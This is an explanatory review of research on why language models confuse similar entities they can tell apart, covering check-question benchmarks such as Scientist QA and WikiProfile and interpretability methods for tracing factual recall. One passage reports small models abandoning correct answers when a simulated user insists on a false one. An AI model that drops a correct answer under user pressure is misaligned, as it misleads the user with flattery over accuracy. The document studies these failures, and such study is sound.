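# Why language models confuse two things they can tell apart, and whether their internal states reveal it

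## What does it mean for a model to know a difference and still mix two things up?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next piece well across an enormous collection of documents. The weights come to hold many facts about people, places and ideas, and the model can often state them when a user asks. Some of its factual errors occur because it hasn't learned the relevant fact. Others involve things it has learned, by some reasonable test. For example, a model can state how two similar people differ and then give an answer that treats one as the other.

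In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with the label Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Both men were associated with the label, but only Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the correct answer was Stewart. The model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues go on to test one possible explanation, which is that the training text links the label much more strongly to Clapton than to Stewart.

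The model's answer is a *conflation* because it gives one entity an attribute, role or identity that belongs to another. The *distinguishing fact* is Clapton's association with the All-Stars, which is true of one man and false of the other, so it settles which is meant. A *check question* tests whether the model can state that fact when someone asks for it directly and separately ("Was Eric Clapton associated with the All-Stars?"). A *stored fact* is one the model can reproduce under at least one favourable condition, without outside help such as web search. Conflation also happens with facts that the prompt supplies, as when a story gives one character a key and another a map and the model swaps them. Those cases depend on *binding*, the link inside a model between an entity and its attribute.

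### Five explanations of one wrong answer

The choice of Clapton does not by itself reveal what went wrong. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, split factual errors into two types, those where the model lacks the answer and those where it errs despite having the knowledge. A finer split is more useful here:

1. The model never learned that Clapton was associated with the All-Stars.
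2. It learned something false, for instance that Stewart was the one associated with them.
3. It stores the fact but does not recall it in response to this question.
4. It recalls the fact, but Clapton's link to the label outweighs it.
5. The right answer, Stewart, exists somewhere in the model's internal activity and never reaches the output.

Check questions can identify much of a model's missing and false knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used them on pairs of similar scientists, and Tong and colleagues later turned the results into a score. The score compares the answers for both candidates because models tend to say "yes" to each. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the question is about Clapton and 0.8 when it is about Stewart. The odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, a ratio of 2.25, which converts back to a probability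 of only 0.69. Tong and colleagues treat a score between 0.25 and 0.75, such as this one, as missing knowledge, since 0.5 means no preference. They count the fact as available above 0.75, while a score below 0.25 means the model confidently prefers the wrong candidate.

They then sample six new answers to the original question. If the fact is available and five or six answers are still wrong, the error is persistent. Two to four wrong answers suggest that the candidates are closer to tied, and that chance determines which one the model gives each time.

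Failure of recall needs a different test, because the model must get the fact right in some setting to show that it stores it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model saw the original article text up to just before the answer, and was asked either to finish the sentence or to answer a question placed there. A fact counts as "encoded" if most of the model's responses on either task are correct. To count as "known", the model must also answer four questions about the fact correctly without that surrounding text, two phrasings in each direction (for example, from a band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer). With thinking, models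 recalled 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know.

A hint can also expose a recall failure. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer and let them continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with multi-token answers. Sok and colleagues accept that a correction alone does not prove the model had stored the answer, since the hint might give it away. As further evidence, they found that the models also solved most of the same errors through their own sampled reasoning. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports a tighter control on a word-naming task. For words that never appeared in 21 attempts, supplying one unit of the word's form raised the success rate above that of a matched retry without the hint, by 50 percentage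 points in English and 30 in Chinese.

In the remaining cases, the model answers the check question correctly but still makes the error. One test is to delete the mention of Warner Bros. Records and ask again. If the model now answers "Stewart", the mention of the label was probably outweighing the distinguishing fact, although deleting it might instead have unblocked recall of that fact. Behaviour alone does not cleanly separate failed recall, outweighing, and an answer that the model computes but does not output. Tong and colleagues are careful to call their categories "operational signatures, not identified latent causes". Identifying the cause requires examining the model's internal computation.

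### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. This account follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does this:

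$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as the layer receives it and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream as it leaves.

The attention output comes from several *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head compares a vector at the current position (the query) with vectors at the current and earlier positions (the keys), and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the attention output. At the end of the Clapton question, one head might bring in information from "Warner Bros. Records" and another from "not associated".

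The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. Its first set of weights detects patterns in the residual stream, and its second set writes a particular vector for each pattern detected. Researchers have compared this to a memory that returns a value for a matching key. Barez and colleagues list factual retrieval as one of the things MLPs often do.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If "Clapton" has a logit of 12, "Stewart" has 10 and every other token is far lower, the odds of "Clapton" over "Stewart" are $e^2$, about 7.4 to 1, and "Clapton" gets about 88% of the probability.

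Because every component adds its output to the same stream, researchers can split the gap between two logits into contributions from individual heads and MLPs. "Outweighed" is therefore fairly literal, since some components raise Stewart's logit relative to Clapton's, others do the reverse, and the second group has the larger total. This split counts only direct contributions, though, and a head may matter mostly through how later layers use its output.

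### Tools for reading and changing internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt. In Ferrando and colleagues' sentiment example, researchers collect activations from positive and negative sentences, train a classifier to separate the two groups, and measure its accuracy on sentences it has not seen. Probes are usually linear, which means they use one direction in the space of activations and score each activation by how far it lies along that direction. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading what the model represents. One safeguard is to train the probe again with randomised labels and measure how much its accuracy drops.

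In an *intervention*, researchers change a model's internal activity and observe the effect on its output. *Patching* runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, replacing one MLP's output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the residual stream, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. For instance, subtracting a multiple of a sentiment direction is enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

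Interventions can also mislead. Zeroing a component can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so the network may normally use a component even if ablating it doesn't change the output.

These tools can, in principle, separate the last two explanations of the Clapton answer. Suppose a probe decodes "Stewart" from the middle layers while the model outputs "Clapton". We can ablate the representation the probe is using and see how the logits change. If Stewart's logit drops, the information was contributing to the output but was outweighed by something stronger. If the logits don't change, and compensation isn't hiding the effect, the information was present but later layers didn't use it.

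*Sparse autoencoders* address a further problem, which is that single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions and so has to overlap them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary $D$. Its training minimises

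$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $z$ records how strongly each direction is active. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The directions are called *features*, and researchers label them by looking at the text that activates them most. A feature such as "record labels" is easier to interpret than a neuron, but the reconstruction always loses something and the labels are interpretations.

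Researchers usually compare detectors of wrong answers by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one. If a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six wrong–right pairs. The exception is 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking and does not set a threshold for raising the alarm. Where wrong answers are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

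### Three senses of "knows"

Saying that a model knows the distinguishing fact can mean any of three things. The model may answer a direct question about the fact correctly, which we can test with check questions. Its activations may contain information about the fact, which we can test with probes. Or it may use that information to compute a given answer, which we can test with interventions. Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the others.

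Whether a model answers a direct question correctly can depend on the question's wording and format. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) points out that a model may complete one sentence about a fact correctly and fail on a paraphrase. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of an open model with 7 billion parameters, using six formats such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store of knowledge, a fact available in one format should appear in any other format the model could already handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 fact–format pairs they could test, the fact had not appeared by the expected point.

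That figure concerns timing, and some of those facts may have been learned later. But Elhelo and colleagues also found separate components for different formats in fully trained models. In one model, they tested facts about countries' official languages. Removing a small set of heads and neurons tied to one format cut accuracy on that format by 29–89%, but cut accuracy on the same facts in other formats by at most 8%. So a yes/no question about Clapton and a forced choice between Clapton and Stewart may rely on partly different parameters. Small changes in scoring can also affect whether a model counts as knowing a fact. Tong and colleagues rescored 453 errors for which an earlier check had marked the relevant knowledge as present, and their newer score put about 15% of them back in the "missing knowledge" range.

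A model that can state a fact when asked directly may also fail to use it in a longer inference. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes models that learned new facts through additional training. Within a few passes over the data, the models recalled these facts almost perfectly when asked directly. Their accuracy on questions that chained facts together was far lower and, in the comparison of training methods, never rose above 0.61. Models may use newly added facts less reliably than facts that appeared many times in their original training, so the gap is probably not the same size for facts about famous musicians.

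Information that can be read from a model's internal states can also go unused. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between readable and used information in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that was told to answer wrongly when labelling statements true or false. They broke a truth probe into sparse autoencoder features and ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating 16 features from the top of both lists flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating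 features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Probe-favoured features therefore have some effect in this model, but they are a poor guide to what drives the answer.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions showing the objects flipped predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count from those positions. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from the same positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. If language models behave similarly, a probe's failure to find a fact is weak evidence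 that the model isn't using it.

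## How often do models mix two things up when they can state the fact that separates them?

Counting these errors requires, for each item, the model's answer to a question that depends on the distinguishing fact and its answers to check questions about that fact. Hu and colleagues collected both kinds of answer in Scientist QA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) about pairs of similar scientists. The evidence is behavioural, so "knows" means only that the model answers a direct question correctly.

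### How Scientist QA works

Hu and colleagues began with 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages, and built a profile of each that lists attributes such as occupation, field, awards and education. To find pairs that a model might confuse, they removed the names and passed each profile through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two short profiles can match closely just because there is little in them to differ, so the similarity score penalises them:

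$$s(A,B) = \cos(\mathbf{e}_A, \mathbf{e}_B)\cdot\frac{n}{n+7}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_A$ and $\mathbf{e}_B$ are the two vectors, $n$ is the number of attributes in the shorter profile, and 7 is the median number per scientist. A pair with $n = 7$ keeps half its similarity, and a pair with $n = 21$ keeps three quarters. The top of this ranking gave 2,958 pairs.

For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a short biography broadly compatible with both people, then added a *decisive constraint*, a statement that rules out exactly one of them. ChatGPT filtered out malformed and unverifiable questions, and a final proofread brought the total to 2,925. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who delivered the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward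 Witten, so the answer is Witten.

Each item comes with two check questions. In this example, they are "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten. The first tests whether the model knows the fact that rules out the wrong candidate, and the second tests whether it knows that the right candidate fits the constraint. The fact is true of one scientist and false of the other, so the correct answer is always "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The models answered every question in a separate conversation, without web search or other tools.

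In the main condition, the prompt contains the two names and the description. A control condition adds both profiles. Hu and colleagues ran four models, each at a low and a high level of thinking. For DeepSeek, the two levels were two versions of the model, one that reasons before answering and one that does not.

| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, profiles supplied | Both check questions right | Wrong among those | Share of errors made with both right |
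|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 76.34% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 0.00% | 86.26% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 3.38% | 59.52% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 0.00% | 79.28% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 0.00% | 97.13% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 0.00% | 97.74% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
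| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 0.00% | 85.54% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 0.00% | 87.04% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

With names only, error rates run from 2.50% to 37.23%. Guessing between two names would give 50%, so DeepSeek's non-reasoning version is closer to chance than its error rate may suggest. With the profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings make no errors, and Claude at low thinking makes 5 instead of 699. The models can therefore read the description, handle the word "never" and compare two people when the prompt contains the facts. They have difficulty retrieving the facts from their weights and applying them. The control doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it, because the profiles supply the fact in either case. The check questions are meant to distinguish the two.

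In six of the eight settings, the models made more than half of their errors on items where they had answered both check questions correctly. Errors with both check questions wrong made up at most 5.50% of the total in any setting.

With more thinking, Claude's error rate falls by about three quarters and DeepSeek's by more than two thirds. The prompt suggested on the project page of *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* forbids explanations and reasoning steps, so a model that does little hidden thinking has almost no chance to work out who won what before it picks a name. But GPT-5.2 barely improves with more thinking, and Gemini gets slightly worse. Gemini's low error rates should also be treated with some caution, because Gemini generated the questions.

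### Are the items sound?

Some of the reference answers may be wrong, because a Wikipedia-based profile can omit a degree or a post. This matters less for errors where the model answered both check questions correctly. If the model knew about an omitted degree, its answer to the check question would also be marked wrong, and the item would be excluded from that group.

The shared biography is a bigger worry because it only has to be broadly compatible with both candidates, so one of its clues may fit the wrong candidate much better. The model then has evidence for both, and choosing the wrong one is a more reasonable mistake than the scoring implies. Models got the same ten questions wrong in all eight settings, including one that separates Jennifer Doudna from Frances Arnold by an award and one that separates Joseph-Louis Lagrange from François Arago by a political office. Hu and colleagues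 read this as a sign that different models share misleading associations. That may be right, but these are also the first questions to recheck for faults.

Ten faulty questions would not change the results much, though, because at least one setting missed 1,489 of the 2,925 questions. The errors also do not come from a simple preference for the more famous scientist. The difficulty extends beyond scientists. On 1,500 new questions in the same format, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly on 7.2% of those about athletes, 9.6% about musicians and 17.4% about buildings.

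All of these rates are for pairs that Hu and colleagues selected for being hard to tell apart, with a constraint written to exclude one of the two. Models presumably mix people up far less often in ordinary use.

### Could lucky guesses explain the errors?

Two yes/no questions are a weak test of knowledge because a model that knows nothing about either scientist can still guess both answers correctly. Its later error would then come from ignorance rather than confusion. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters.

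Suppose that on each item the model knows either both facts or neither. When it knows both, it always answers both check questions correctly. When it knows neither, it guesses each answer independently with a 50% chance of being right, so it gets both right a quarter of the time, one right half the time and neither right a quarter of the time. It therefore gets at least one question wrong on three quarters of the items it guesses and on none of the items it knows.

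Claude at low thinking failed at least one check question on 692 items. On these assumptions, it guessed on $692 \times 4/3 \approx 923$ items and passed about 231 of them by luck, which is 7.9% of the benchmark. But it passed both check questions and still chose the wrong scientist on 424 items, or 14.5%. Even if every lucky pass led to a wrong choice, lucky guessing would not explain the other 193 errors.

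| Model and setting | Both check questions right, choice wrong | Lucky passes if the model flips coins | Both check questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 424 | 231 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 66 | 134 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 600 | 395 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 140 | 202 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 57 | 28 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 74 | 22 | 0 |
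| GPT-5.2, low | 198 | 141 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 159 | 126 | 17 |

Six settings clear this bar, though GPT-5.2 at high thinking does so only narrowly. Claude and DeepSeek at high thinking do not, so guessing could in principle account for every error they made with both check questions right. The bar is strict, because a model guessing between two names should choose the right one about half the time. Halving the number of lucky passes to allow for this gives 101 for DeepSeek, below its 140 errors, and 67 for Claude, about equal to its 66.

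The coin-flipping assumption also leads to a false prediction. If it were true, models would get both check questions wrong as often as they got both right by luck, so the last two columns of the table would match. For Claude at low thinking, the predicted number is 231 and the actual number is 25.

This seems to happen because a model that lacks the facts tends to give the same answer about both scientists. The correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other, so the model gets exactly one right. Claude at low thinking gave the same answer twice on 667 items, and in 73% of them that answer was "no". DeepSeek's non-reasoning version did so on 1,133 items, mostly answering "yes".

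Symmetry gives a better estimate of luck. A model with no idea which of two scientists won a prize should get the pair exactly backwards as often as it gets it exactly right. The number of double failures is therefore a fair estimate of the number of lucky double passes on items where the model has no information. Errors clearly outnumber these estimated lucky passes in all eight settings, including Claude at high thinking (66 to 16) and DeepSeek's reasoning version (140 to 44).

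Neither calculation excludes the possibility that the model might know one of the two facts and guess the other. It would then answer both questions correctly half the time, get one right the other half, and almost never get both wrong, which resembles the actual pattern. For Claude at low thinking, more than 600 passes on both questions could have depended on a lucky guess, and these could include all 424 errors. So the counts do not show that the model knew *both* facts in these cases.

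But a model needs only one of the two facts. If it knows that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics, it can rule him out. If it knows only that Witten didn't, it can still work out the answer, because Witten fits the constraint and only one candidate can be right. The second inference is less direct, and the models are worse at it. In all eight settings, when models got exactly one check question right, they chose the wrong scientist more often if they had missed the fact that rules him out. GPT-5.2 at high thinking chose wrongly 46% of the time when it missed that fact and 32% of the time when it missed the other.

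Chance affects the main question too, because a model that slightly favours the right scientist will sometimes choose the other. One answer per item isn't enough to tell this apart from a stable mistake.

It would be hard to explain away all of these errors. At low thinking, Gemini made them on 2% of the questions, GPT on 7%, Claude on 15% and DeepSeek on 21%. At high thinking, the rates were lower for Claude (2%) and DeepSeek (5%), and for these two that conclusion depends on the symmetry estimate.

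### Errors despite knowledge on ordinary questions

Scientist QA uses pairs chosen because they are easy to confuse. An earlier study by Simhi and colleagues, who distinguish ignorance from error despite knowledge, used ordinary trivia and a more demanding test of knowledge. They gave three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) questions from two standard collections, with three worked examples in the prompt, and took six answers to each question. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were correct and as ignorant if none was, and set aside the remaining cases.

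They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. The mildest told the model to be entirely factual and precise. A second used a persona, a third contained a story about a weak student sitting a hard test, and a fourth put three question-and-answer pairs with false answers before the real question.

The models got 4–12% of the known questions wrong under the mildest prompt and 11–24% wrong after the false examples. Several of the published errors look like conflations. Llama first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then the Arctic fox, and Mistral first placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, then in the Pacific. However, the rates include all kinds of wrong answers, and there is no separate figure for conflation. The mild prompt also had one worked example, compared with three in the knowledge test, which may have caused some of the errors.

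Simhi and colleagues also tried putting an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" in front of the prompt. This corrected 9–51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 1–3% of the errors from ignorance. The instruction adds no facts, so we would expect this difference if the model really did know the correct answers in the first group.

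### Stored facts that models cannot recall

Those three models are small and now old. For larger ones, the most detailed measurements come from WikiProfile, the benchmark of 2,150 Wikipedia facts by Calderon and colleagues. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, taking eight responses to each question. Let $g(q)$ be the share of gradable responses to question $q$ that are correct. The two definitions are then:

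$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in \mathcal{Q}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

A model has encoded a fact if it succeeds on at least one of the two tasks that include the article text ($\mathcal{E}_f$), but it knows the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions without the text ($\mathcal{Q}_f$). Suppose a model answers each question eight times. It gets 8 and 7 responses right on the two questions that name the band and ask for the club, and 6 and 3 right on the two that name the club and ask for the band. If it can complete the article, it has encoded the fact, but it doesn't count as knowing it because it got only 3 of eight responses right on the last question.

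The frontier models encoded 95–98% of facts but couldn't recall a quarter to a third without thinking. That gap is therefore partly due to the definitions. But under a less strict definition, which counts only questions in the same direction as the article, GPT-5 still failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded. Even with thinking, the frontier models failed on 11–12% of all the facts, and recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

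Increasing model size reduces failures to encode facts more than failures to recall them. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion), while the share that the models encoded but could not recall without thinking rose as high as 40%.

Recall failures are concentrated in two cases, and the first is rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. All the frontier models showed the same pattern.

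The second is reversed questions, which ask for a fact in the opposite direction from the article that states it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the article's direction, and 74% when asked in reverse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. Previous researchers had called the drop in recall the "reversal curse" and often took it to mean that models learn a link in one direction only, which doesn't fit the multiple-choice results.

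Thinking helps most in these hard cases. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and narrowed GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2. For models trained to think, the recovery rate was 40–65% for encoded facts and at most 20% for facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistent, whereas it should have made them less consistent if it worked mainly by producing more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

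WikiProfile doesn't measure how often models conflate entities, since it has no pairs of similar entities and its wrong answers can be of any kind. It does show that strong models often fail to recall facts they have stored, so failed recall is a plausible source of conflation. This explanation fits Scientist QA imperfectly, because Scientist QA prints both candidates' names. In that respect it resembles the multiple-choice version of WikiProfile, where reversed facts caused no extra difficulty. A model answering Scientist QA doesn't have to produce a name, but it does have to recall the fact behind the constraint while a paragraph of other clues influences its answer.

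### The same question in other words

Several 2026 studies show that wording alone can change a model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and on paraphrases that automatic checks had confirmed as equivalent. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 92–98% of the pairs they reviewed. The models' average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points between wordings, but for some models up to 23% of individual answers switched between right and wrong.

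This explains an apparent conflict with WikiProfile, where Calderon and colleagues ran 104 tests for an effect of phrasing and found no significant effect. They compared whole distributions of scores, which stay the same if a rewording corrects the answers on some facts and makes the answers on as many others wrong.

Some instability comes from random sampling, so wording needs a comparison against it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the same group took five samples for each of seven wordings, using four models and three sets of questions. Two answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations. For example, the open model Qwen-3 8B disagreed with itself 6.6% of the time when it answered the same TruthfulQA question twice, and 17.2% of the time when the wording changed. TruthfulQA is a collection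 of questions that invite common misconceptions. (The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right in any wording, so it had almost nothing to lose.)

Changing the instructions can also shift average scores. *PROOF* (2026) reports results for 18 models on questions where the fact, the answer options and the correct choice stayed fixed. An instruction to be concise lowered one Qwen2.5 model's score by 26.5 points and raised an IBM Granite model's score by 14.8. A false hint lowered another model's score by 33.2 points.

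For a check question, this means that a single failure is poor evidence of ignorance. A single success has limits as well. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted the wrong answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B by whether any equivalent rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling method produced the right answer. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were correctable in this way, and 36% never were. (In the remaining 2%, the model at some point said it was unsure.)

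The 62% figure may overstate the amount of hidden knowledge, because the typical correctable question was answered correctly on only about one rewording in seven. Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six, and by that standard most of these facts would not count as known. Still, the division into correctable and other errors helps predict which errors can be repaired. Among methods that use a model's uncertainty to find and repair errors, about 30% of the flagged errors in the correctable group were corrected, compared with 4% in the other group. The methods used only the original question, so this result doesn't just repeat the rewording test.

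Models can give up a correct answer when a user disputes it, even if they answered correctly when the question was reworded. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) selected questions that small open models answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer of the same type, such as another person or another place. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 95.8% of these questions, and Qwen 3.5 9B on 55.4%.

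Dutta and colleagues next asked the question again, with either all or little of the earlier conversation still in the prompt. In a controlled comparison of 46 cases, Llama answered correctly 16 times with the full conversation and 42 times when the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral reply, so the false answer had not replaced the stored fact. No other model showed such a difference after correction for multiple tests, and several mostly returned to the correct answer even with the full conversation in the prompt. These errors arise differently from those in Scientist QA, because here someone is actively pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

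### Newer models

Scientist QA's error rates come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced or overtaken all four, and they are much stronger in general. In *PLE* (2026), a set of 85 engineering tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 14% at best, while Gemini 4 Argon reaches 43% and Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 51%. Those tasks don't test whether a model confuses similar people, so they don't directly measure how far conflation has fallen.

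There is little evidence about factual confusion in newer models. The project page for Scientist QA shows a single answer from a chat website, in which GPT-5.5 Instant, a later model than the one in the main results, fails a question about Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The description in the question ends with the statement that the scientist did not formulate special relativity, but the model answers "Einstein".

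*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests recall more broadly, using questions about little-known subjects on which documented accounts differ. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave all the documented accounts on 52.38% of the questions. When the strongest models failed, they usually still gave some of the accounts. Reasoning improved the larger Qwen3.5 models by 0.7 to 4.4 points and made the two smallest slightly worse. Models newer than those in Scientist QA therefore still have incomplete recall, at least of obscure facts. Finding out whether they also still confuse well-known scientists would require rerunning the same 2,925 questions, with several samples of each answer and check questions in more than one wording.

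## How does a model recall a stored fact about a named entity?

Behavioural tests show that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it or use it. To find out why, researchers trace the fact through the network, from the name in the prompt to the word the model outputs. All the internal evidence in this section comes from open models or from small networks that researchers trained themselves. The studies that trace recall in most detail used models released between 2019 and 2024, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so their findings may not fully apply to the commercial models tested on Scientist QA.

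### From a name to an answer in three steps

The standard account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). Each model received about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". The sample included only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the account describes successful recall.

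In the first step, the early layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at the last token of its name. Attention reaches only the current and earlier tokens, so this is the first position that can draw on the whole name. When a prompt begins with the name, this position has no access to the rest of the sentence, so the early layers add many attributes of Beats Music there, whichever one is needed to complete the prompt.

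To measure this enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the residual stream at that position into a ranking of words, with the conversion the model applies after its last layer. They then measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, whereas the average of the name's initial token vectors gave 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Most of the enrichment comes from the early MLPs. In GPT-2, zeroing their output at the name's last token for ten consecutive layers cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

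The second step brings the relation ("is owned by") to the final position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the final position to the words outside the name, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the name itself lowered it by up to 60%, but the largest drop came in later layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the name, and this order held whether the relation or the name came first in the sentence.

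In the third step, attention heads at the final position extract one attribute from the enriched name. In GPT-2, the attention output in at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top word for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the name reduced the share for attention outputs to 30.2%.

The heads can extract an attribute that isn't the most prominent one at the name's position. The eventual answer ranked about 1,000th there on average, but first in the attention output. Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment of the name's representation. When Geva and colleagues replaced the enriched representation with one from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

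Some of this evidence relies on reading words from intermediate layers, which is only an approximation, especially in early layers. The experiments that block attention don't depend on this approximation, but information can still pass between positions in layers outside the blocked window.

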